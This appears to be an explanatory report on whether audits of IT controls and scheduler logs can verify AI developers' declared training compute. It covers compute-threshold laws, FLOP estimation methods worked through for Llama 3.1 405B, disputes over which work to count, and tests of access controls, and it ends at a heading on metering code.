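# Can Audits of IT Controls and Logs Verify What AI Developers Declare About Their Compute Use?

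## What do AI developers declare about their compute, and to whom?

Several laws now apply only to AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computing ("compute"), and most of the evidence about that amount is in the developer's own records. A compute-use declaration is a developer's statement to a regulator, an auditor, investors or the public about how much compute it used, or for what. Auditors already test whether a company's computer records are reliable, mostly because financial accounts depend on them. Whether the same tests can support a declaration about compute depends first on what developers declare, and the law requires them to declare rather little.

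### Units and records

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. For large models, the total reaches 10^25 or 10^26, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. Chipmakers often write FLOPS to mean operations per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than a total.

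In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The first long run, pretraining, teaches a language model to predict text. Later rounds include fine-tuning, which uses selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score on each attempt guides how the weights are adjusted. Answering users' requests, known as inference, is not training, but it also takes a great deal of compute.

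The work runs on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which fast networks join into a cluster inside a data centre. One chip reserved or running for one hour is a chip-hour. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which the workload achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in a number format widely used for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes some 70 million chip-hours, or about two months on 50,000 chips, while 10^25 FLOP takes about six days on the same cluster.

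The job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to workloads, records who ran what, on which chips and when. Telemetry consists of automatic readings from chips and servers, such as activity, power and temperature. Neither normally includes a running count of the FLOP that go into a model. Someone at the developer has to decide which jobs belong to the model and then calculate the total.

### A total, a division and a negative

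Declarations about compute come in three forms, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The simplest declaration is the total FLOP used to train one model. The difficulty is deciding which compute to count. Developers try out many training recipes on a small scale before they commit to a large run, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who describes companies "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". A total for the finished model usually leaves those experiments out. A company can therefore use far more compute for research than it declares for any model it has released, without misreporting anything.

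A developer can also declare how it divides its computing between training, research and customers. This interests investors because serving customers brings in revenue, while training is a bet on future revenue. To declare the division, the developer has to decide which computing counts as its own, as well as which counts towards a model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that counts as OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's high estimate for this computing is up to roughly a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, enough to change every percentage in a division. Willison (2026) reported that, in a video for investors before its stock market listing, Anthropic described training and serving its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anyone dividing up that fleet has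 to combine the records of four chip families and find a common measure for them.

A developer can also make a negative claim, that a model, or every model it has, falls below some threshold. Anthropic made one in early 2025. Willison (2025) reproduced a note relaying the company's message that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", though future models would be much bigger. A negative claim about a single named model puts an upper limit on its total compute, and the records of that model's training can in principle support it. The claim "We have no model above the threshold" is much harder to support, because it covers every run on every cluster, including runs for models that the public has never heard of, and a single omitted run can make it false.

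In all three forms, the usual risk is understatement. Legal duties begin above a threshold, so a developer that wants to avoid them gains from declaring a low figure. It can do so without forging any records, by leaving out reinforcement learning, booking part of a training run as research, or omitting work on a rented cluster whose logs are in someone else's system. Each of these can also be an honest mistake. When a declaration divides compute by purpose, the total is fixed, so any hours missing from training are counted under another purpose, usually research or serving customers.

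Developers do sometimes overstate their compute to those impressed by size, such as investors, but overstatement is easier to catch than omission. An auditor can pick an entry and ask for proof that the work took place. Omitted work has no entry to check, so the auditor needs another source to show what should have been declared.

### Which rules turn on compute

Four current laws and one defunct US order use training compute to determine which models they cover. They differ in whether anyone must report how much compute was used.

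| Rule | Threshold for training compute | Does the text require a compute figure? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in documentation that the regulator can request | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No, though the state office can ask for further information | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
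| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | No, though the state agency can ask for further information | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data | For large clusters, their total computing power | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

Only the EU AI Act requires developers to state how much compute they used. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation and question the figure. Some open-source models are exempt. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within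 two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Providers calculate the figure themselves, and the Commission has issued guidance on how to do so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. The law counts the compute a developer intends to use as well as what it has already used. "Large" frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue, have further duties.

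When a frontier developer releases a frontier model, the statute requires it to publish a transparency report. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The documents the law requires don't have to state training compute, even though training compute determines whether the law applies.

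In practice, developers classify themselves, and legal advisers treat this as the first step in complying. Mondaq published advice that in-house lawyers should determine whether their organisation qualifies as a frontier developer. For New York, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) recommends a "coverage memorandum" that records, among other things, the company's "computing assumptions". Such a memorandum would be a good starting point for an auditor, but it is an internal document, and none of the three state laws expressly requires anyone to write or file one.

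A mistaken self-classification is hard to detect from outside. A developer that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold publishes nothing, so there is no false document to use as evidence against it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A wrong compute figure does not obviously fit any of these categories, and the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

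New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same transparency report. The law dates from December 2025, and the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended version identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute. The 10^26 threshold still determines whether a model is a frontier model.

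New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which California does not. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is already open. The statement must cover identity, addresses, ownership and contact persons. It must also contain all the information the office requires, and the office could plausibly use that wording to ask for a compute figure. Because the Act penalises false information in the statement, a false figure would then be an offence in its own right, which is not clearly the case in California.

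Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An earlier, engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same list of report items and a similar open-ended disclosure statement, and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, went further than the states in one way. It required companies to report to the federal government on their training of models above 10^26 operations, and it required owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster's capacity limits how much compute can be used on it, so a regulator who knows the capacity can ask about any part that the declared use doesn't account for. No federal rule has replaced the order. A later federal order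 set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it contains no compute figure and leaves the definition of those models to the director of the National Security Agency.

Developers disclose so little that the public relies mainly on outsiders' estimates to know which models exceed the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used such estimates when it wrote that only a few models exceeded the California threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring also count a handful, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

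According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, with a first report due by 1 January 2027. One factor it must weigh is "external verifiability", so that parties other than the developer can check the definitions. The department can only recommend changes. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with this yearly report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, still lists which companies the policy should cover among the choices that California faces.

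### The dispute over a lower threshold

In late 2026, a debate over where to set a regulatory threshold for AI became a debate over how much compute the leading models had used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation on AI safety, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was under discussion. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading frontier models. He argued that it would burden smaller developers with rules meant for the most advanced systems, and that the richest laboratories would absorb the cost most easily.

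The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate what the company spends on training. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier of AI, and much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 would therefore miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 instead since June. McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons and that disclosing them has drawbacks, but thought the matter was now important enough to justify disclosure.

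Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, repeated the claim the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

If the claim is right, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude releases, because California does not count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models, but for those releases it would be doing so voluntarily.

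As reported, though, the claim gives an outsider very little to test. It doesn't name the models below the line, give any totals or describe how the compute was counted. "Most" leaves open how many models were above 10^26, and by how much. It is also unclear whether the count covers everything that the statute counts. This matters because, as Kaplan himself pointed out in answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit pretraining, reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining results stay the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A compute total that stopped at the end of pretraining would leave out the reinforcement learning that made the difference, which SB 53 expressly includes. The reports don't indicate whether Anthropic counted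 this way.

Sacks and McCandlish may both be right. Sacks was speaking of leading models in general, while McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but concedes that Anthropic cannot see their data. Anthropic's possible motives do little to settle the matter. It was arguing for a threshold that, by McCandlish's account, may affect it more than most other developers, which counts in favour of the claim. But a low figure also keeps models outside current state laws, and investors value a reputation for efficiency.

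A lower threshold would cover more models, but auditors would also need much more complete records to check a developer's claim to be below it. The 50,000 H100 chips from before provide about 440 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 16% of them, and a gap that large in the logs should be hard to miss. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use 1.6%. On the larger fleets that leading developers now have, the share would be even smaller, and could disappear among failed jobs, maintenance and idle time.

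### What "verifiable" means

Here, a declaration is verifiable if an outsider with stated access could detect a material error in it. The access must be stated because a reader of a press statement, an auditor with a copy of the scheduler's records and an inspector who can walk through the data centre may reach different conclusions about the same declaration. An error is material if it would change the legal result or a decision that someone bases on the figure. For a model declared at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total would have to be five times higher before California's law applied. For one declared at 9 × 10^25, it would have to be only a little more than a tenth higher. In both cases, the outsider needs to establish only whether the true total crosses the threshold, not its exact value.

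By that standard, nobody can verify McCandlish's statement from press reports alone. An auditor with the scheduler's records for every cluster Anthropic used might be able to, if the records are complete and someone can convert them into FLOP.

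## How is a training-compute figure calculated from logs?

A developer can calculate training compute from how long its chips ran, or from how much arithmetic the model needed. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU AI Act, describes both methods and lets developers choose. The methods use largely different records, so an auditor who can do both calculations can check one against the other.

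### The two formulas

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation. When the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

The architecture method needs no information about the chips. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each token goes through a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. The forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. (A model's parameters are, near enough, its weights.) A dense model uses all its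 parameters for every token, so for a large model of this kind

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

D counts every token that the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer of a model with 2.6 billion parameters made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would give a figure 164 times too low.

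| Input | Where an auditor can find it | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | The job scheduler's record of chips assigned to each job | Counting every chip in the cluster |
| Time (L) | The scheduler's start and end times | Using the dates of the whole project |
| Peak speed (H) | The hardware inventory, the chipmaker's specification and the number format in the training settings | Using the peak for a different number format |
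| Utilisation (U) | Step times in the training log, or telemetry from the chips | Using the share of time that the chips were busy |
| Parameters (P) | The model's configuration file or its saved weights | Including parameters that most tokens never use |
| Tokens (D) | The training log: steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence | Using the size of the dataset |

The training software writes its own log during the run, separate from the scheduler's, usually adding a line every few steps. Nvidia's guide to testing chips on Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, includes a sample log. After 50 steps, it shows 12,600 sequences of text consumed and a step time of 12.8 seconds. Each sequence has 8,192 tokens, and Nvidia puts the arithmetic for one sequence at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, so the 50 steps took about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. For a real training run, an auditor would do the same multiplication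 over something like a million steps.

Utilisation is the hardest input to determine, partly because developers usually calculate it with the architecture method. Nvidia's formula divides the arithmetic the model needs for one step by the arithmetic all the chips could have done at peak speed in the time the step took. If a developer puts this utilisation into the hardware formula, both calculations use the architecture method's count of operations per token. Comparing the two results still tests whether the chip-hours fit the number of tokens, but it can't reveal a mistake in the operations per token, because both results contain the same mistake.

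Counters inside the chips offer a more independent measure, since they record how much of the time the arithmetic units are active. The telemetry reading that engineers commonly call "GPU utilisation" can't replace these counters because it measures the share of time in which the chip had any work at all. It can be near 100% while the chip achieves 40% of its peak speed.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

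Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough about it for outsiders to try both methods. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This matches the figure in Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper presents 3.8 × 10^25 as a pretraining budget that Meta used to choose the model's size. Meta may have calculated that budget with the same formula before training.

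For the hardware method, Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. Nvidia rates the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta uses for its utilisation figures. Running continuously at that speed, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the architecture figure by this total gives an implied utilisation of about 35%.

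Meta's paper reports GPU utilization of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training. At those rates, the hardware method gives 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10–25% more than the architecture method.

Some of the gap arises because the factor of six covers arithmetic on the parameters but leaves out most of attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others in the same sequence. Nvidia's figure for one sequence is 9% higher than 6 × P × D, which is about what attention would add. Over the whole run, Nvidia's count gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and raises the implied utilisation to nearly 38%. Attention also takes more arithmetic per token as sequences get longer. Meta trained one stage on sequences of 131,072 tokens, 16 times as long as Nvidia's. At that length, attention could take more arithmetic than the parameters do, in which case the formula would miss more than half of the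 stage's arithmetic.

Most of the rest is probably time in which the chips did no useful arithmetic. In the main configuration that Meta describes, each chip achieved 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 28.7 million chip-hours, which is about 2.1 million, or 7%, fewer than Meta reported. Meta counted more than 400 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, 148 of them due to faulty GPUs. After an interruption, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats any work done since. A passage that Willison quotes from the paper describes chips waiting while others save checkpoints or exchange data, and speed varying by 1–2% with the heat of the day. Some of the hours may also have been used for fine-tuning, because the model card gives one total for all the GPU time required to train the model.

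Any of these could be large enough to matter, and Meta's public documents don't show how many hours went to each. An auditor could work this out from the scheduler's records, because restarts and fine-tuning normally appear there as separate jobs.

The Llama documents also show how easily an outsider can pick the wrong input. The cluster had 24,000 GPUs, but Meta used at most 16,384 of them for pretraining. With 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 78 days. Someone who mistook the 54 days in the interruption table for the length of the run would calculate 21 million chip-hours, nearly a third too few.

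An auditor doesn't always need a precise utilisation figure. The peak figure for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.1 × 10^26, is slightly above the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, but the model would have crossed that threshold only if its chips had averaged at least 91% of peak speed, more than twice the best figure Meta reported. It would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 at only 9%. If the chip-hours are right, any plausible utilisation puts the model above the EU threshold and below the American one.

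### Recomputation, number formats and newer kinds of model

The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them, a technique called recomputation or activation checkpointing. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so the chips do a third more work than they would without recomputation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, that uses a factor of eight instead of the architecture method's six.

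Counters on the chips include recomputed operations, while the architecture method leaves them out. Two honest people can therefore report different totals for the same run, depending on which method their utilisation figure came from. Recomputation can't explain much of the gap for Llama, though, because Meta didn't use it when pretraining on 8,192-token sequences.

An auditor who sees a utilisation figure needs to know which peak speed the developer divided by, because a chip's peak depends on the number format. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, twice the 16-bit figure. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. An H100 that achieves 400 trillion operations per second is at 40% of its 16-bit peak or 20% of its 8-bit peak, and multiplying either percentage by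 its own peak leads to the right total. If someone copies the 20% from one document and the 16-bit peak from another, the total comes out at half its true value.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into many groups, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. P must therefore be the number of parameters used for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting the total into the formula would overstate the compute fifteenfold. The configuration file should give both numbers, but an outsider who knows only the total can't use the formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose a dense design, in which every token uses all the parameters, because training is more stable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses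 the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

The simple formula fits reinforcement learning least well. The model generates attempts using only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token, while training on those attempts takes about six. If D includes only the tokens the model learned from, the formula omits all the compute used to generate attempts.

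The Commission says, for example, that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward training compute. If the model being trained wrote the samples and they are equally long, generating them takes 200 units of compute and training on the best 10 takes 60. Counting only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

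For Llama 3.1, the omission is small. Meta reports using over 25 million synthetic examples in fine-tuning. Even if each was 1,000 tokens long and the largest model generated 30 candidates for every one Meta kept, generating them would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of pretraining. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the share may be higher for recent models.

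The hardware method covers the time a model spends generating text during reinforcement learning, provided the calculation includes those jobs. Chips usually run at much lower utilisation when a model generates text one token at a time than in pretraining. Each phase therefore needs its own utilisation figure, because applying the pretraining figure to reinforcement learning would overstate the compute.

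### How errors combine

When someone multiplies several uncertain numbers, the percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, as long as the errors are small and independent. Suppose an auditor knows the number of chips to within 1%, the hours to within 3% and the utilisation to within 10%. The error in the total is

√(1² + 3² + 10²) ≈ 10.5%.

Almost all of this error comes from uncertainty about utilisation. Perfect records of chips and hours would reduce the error only to 10%, while halving the uncertainty in utilisation would reduce it to about 6%. Once an auditor has confirmed that no jobs are missing from the log, they should therefore put their remaining effort into checking how the developer measured utilisation.

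The errors may not be independent. A developer that wants a low total can understate every input, and the three errors in the example would then add up to nearly 14%. Splitting the run into many periods tends to reduce the total error when each period is measured separately, because the errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct a wrong utilisation figure used in every period.

Mixed hardware is another source of error. For clusters with several types of chip, the Commission suggests averaging their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. For example, a cluster might have 10,000 chips with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second running at 30% utilisation, and 10,000 with a peak of 300 trillion running at 50%. Multiplying the average peak of 650 trillion by the simple average utilisation of 40% overstates the cluster's compute by about 16%. Calculating each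 type separately avoids this error, and is the only safe method for a company such as Anthropic, which has chips from four suppliers.

### The Commission's rules for estimates

The Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because providers may have trouble getting precise figures, for example when they estimate before training has finished. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

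Both results for Llama 3.1 405B fit within that margin. Near the threshold, the margin is wide enough to affect the outcome, because any reported figure above roughly 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could be within 30% of a true figure over the EU's line. For example, a provider could report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. An auditor who finds an error larger than 30% has not necessarily found a breach of the guidelines, because the test depends on the provider's own judgement. The documented assumptions would show whether that judgement was reasonable.

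The guidelines also give "training compute" two meanings. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider must estimate its cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, only the compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters counts. The same logs can therefore yield two correct figures, so a declaration is ambiguous unless the provider specifies which meaning applies.

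According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. California's statute contains no formula or margin of error.

### The dispute over what to count

Deciding which work to count can change the total far more than an error in utilisation. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model, each with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases the best. Counting only the released version puts the total below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while counting all four gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

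The Frontier Model Forum, a body that represents large AI companies, published guidelines on measuring training compute in May 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) reports that the Forum would count only end-to-end training, exclude recomputation and discarded branches, and let the calculation vary with the context. The paper objects that developers could then shift much of a project into the exempt categories. It proposes counting all the compute a developer spends on developing a model, whether or not that compute went into the final version.

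They allow two main exceptions. One is for resources that others have made freely available, since their compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving out that model's compute. The other exception is for work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each such exemption in writing.

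The Commission's guidelines came out two months after its 2025 consultation and fall between the two positions.

| Work | Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues describe it | Casper and colleagues | European Commission, for cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Count | May leave out |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Leave out discarded branches | Count | May leave out if only people learned from them |
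| Generating synthetic data | Count only end-to-end training | Count | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data are public |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Count only end-to-end training | Count, unless it is a free outside resource | May leave out |
| Safety tests | Not described | May leave out if they only reduce risk | May leave out if purely diagnostic |

There is a fairly strong case for leaving recomputation out of the figure. It doesn't make a model more capable, and it adds at most about a third to the total. Leaving it out also makes the hardware method consistent with the architecture method. If it were counted, two developers who trained identical models could report different figures because one had more memory.

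Casper and colleagues have a stronger argument about discarded branches, because there is no limit to how many a developer can train. The Commission's exemption depends on how a branch contributed to the final model. The compute for several versions all counts if the developer merges their weights into the final model, but it need not count if researchers only learn from failed versions which settings to avoid. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. Picking the best of four finished models, for example, is arguably a lesson learnt by humans, but it also makes the released model better.

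The largest amounts of compute at issue involve distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another of the company's models, whose outputs the developer used to train V3. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much greater.

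The example also shows how counting the teacher's compute in full can lead to double counting. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so adding R1's entire training to V3's total would count that base twice. A company that uses one teacher for ten students would similarly have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute towards each student or divide it among them. Under the Commission's rules, the compute a teacher uses to write non-public training data counts towards the student, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. This avoids double counting but leaves a loophole. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a student whose declared compute is a small fraction of the total used to produce it.

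Some of the wider count would have to be estimated. A developer that buys training data from another company's closed model can't know how many FLOP were used to produce it. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate that number from the price and what it knows about the provider, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because an invoice is easier to audit than another company's compute use.

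They would require every developer to produce an itemised report explaining its estimates and exemptions. If the report listed pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, abandoned runs and teacher models separately, with the jobs and chip-hours for each, an auditor could check each line against the scheduler's records and add up the lines under any of the three sets of rules. With only a single total, the auditor could not tell an arithmetic mistake from a narrow choice of what to count.

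## How do auditors test access, change and logging controls?

An itemised compute report helps an auditor only if the scheduler's records behind it are reliable. Suppose a developer reports 30 million chip-hours of pretraining, and its records add up to the same total. The match is weak evidence if 200 engineers could have edited those records, or if the program that adds up the hours skips some jobs. Auditors therefore test the system that produces the records as well as the records.

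### Why a figure depends on general controls

IT general controls are the rules and procedures that protect a system's records, covering access to the system, changes to it and its daily operation. The methods for testing them come mostly from financial auditing, where the international standard is ISA 315. The Australian version, *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement*, published by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), has an appendix that lists typical controls and the risks they address.

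The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, has a manual for such tests, the *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (FISCAM). The current version dates from June 2026. GAO wrote it mainly for financial audits but also recommends it for other work in which an auditor's findings depend on information from a computer system. An audit of a compute-use declaration is work of this kind.

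The declaration depends on metering code, the programs that read the scheduler's records, add up the chip-hours and assign them to models. The code might reject any job that has no project label, a check that directly affects the total. General controls affect the total only indirectly, by stopping people from switching off the check or editing the hours afterwards. AUASB's staff bulletin *ASA 315 and the Auditor’s Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) explains that general controls alone are not precise enough to deal with errors in a figure, but that more direct checks may depend on them. General controls also don't prevent mistakes by people who are allowed to use the system.

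If general controls fail and nothing compensates for the failure, the auditor may be unable to rely on any report the system generates. The auditor can sometimes test a report directly by tracing its figures to source data, but AUASB warns that some systems are too complex for this.

### Design, operation and kinds of evidence

Auditors ask whether a control could work, whether it exists and whether it worked throughout the audit period. For example, a company may require a second engineer to approve every change to the metering code. This control is poorly designed if the author of a change can choose a friend on the same team who approves everything unread. Even a well-designed control may exist only on paper because nobody has turned on the setting that enforces it. If the setting is on, engineers may still have bypassed it for three weeks in March to meet a deadline. Auditors call a control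 operationally effective if it worked consistently throughout that period and was applied by people with the authority and skill to do so.

GAO describes four ways to gather evidence, which on a training cluster might look like this:

| Method | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the scheduler's administrator how a colleague gets administrator rights | Not sufficient without other evidence |
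| Observation | Watch the administrator handle a request | No evidence about any other day |
| Inspection | Read past requests, approvals and the current permission settings | Most of the documents come from the developer, so the auditor has to check their reliability too |
| Reperformance | Repeat the developer's own comparison of administrators with current staff | A mistake in the starting list carries over into the result |

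A written policy is evidence only of a control's design. An auditor who reads a well-drafted logging policy and interviews its author learns almost nothing about whether the logs were on. Combining inquiry with inspection or reperformance usually gives more assurance than combining it with observation, because people tend to follow the rules while an auditor is watching.

AUASB advises auditors to test general controls every year if they plan to rely on them. A training run can span two audit years, and the experiments and synthetic data that count towards a model's compute figure may be even older. The test period should therefore follow the model's development instead of the developer's financial year.

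### Access: who could have altered the records?

The auditor first needs a list of everyone who can alter the scheduler, the telemetry database and the log store. The auditor watches an administrator export this list from each system, since a manager's spreadsheet would show only who should have access. The auditor also checks the export query, because a filter such as "current employees only" would leave out some of the accounts that matter most.

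One list per system may not be enough. AUASB separates the application from the database, operating system and network beneath it, and each has its own administrators. An engineer with no special rights in the scheduler might still be able to open its database and change a job's label from "pretraining" to "research". Someone with administrator rights over the server can create new users or run programs that override other controls. Physical access to the machines can also let someone override controls. The lists should also include accounts that belong to programs, such as backup tools and deployment scripts, because anyone who can use a program's password has its rights.

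Next, the auditor compares the list with staff records. If an engineer left on 12 June and kept access until 3 July, the control failed for 21 days, and the auditor checks whether the account was used in that time. People who changed teams are easier to miss than leavers, because they are still in the staff records. Contractors may not be in those records, so the auditor needs the contracts or the agency's list.

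The auditor takes a sample of the access rights granted during the year and looks for a request and an authorized person's approval, dated before access began. The rights in the system should be no wider than those requested. Many companies also review all access every few months. To test a review, the auditor checks that the reviewer had the full list and did not approve their own rights, and that the accounts marked for removal were actually removed.

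Lastly, auditors check separation of duties, which means that no one person holds a risky combination of rights. GAO expects management to identify these combinations, split them between people where possible, and use another control where they can't be split. On a training cluster, a person who runs large jobs shouldn't be able to edit the records of finished jobs, and the person who prepares the declaration shouldn't be able to change the data behind it. If only three people on a small infrastructure team understand the scheduler, all three may need full rights. Someone outside the team could then review a log of every edit they make.

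On a research cluster, the access rights to restrict are those to alter or delete finished records, relabel jobs and change what the scheduler records. An auditor who copied a financial checklist would probably test the wrong access right. AUASB gives the example that only authorised users should be able to update jobs in the scheduling software. That suits a company whose scheduler runs a few fixed jobs each night, such as posting payments, but on a research cluster hundreds of people need to submit new jobs all day.

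Weak access controls can also make an otherwise effective control unreliable. AUASB describes an accounting system with a good control over changes, but no protection for the database that stores the usernames and passwords of the people authorised to make changes. Anyone who got into that database could have acted as an authorised user. The auditor may then not be able to rely on the successful test of the change control, and may have to search the logs for changes instead.

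### Changes to the metering code

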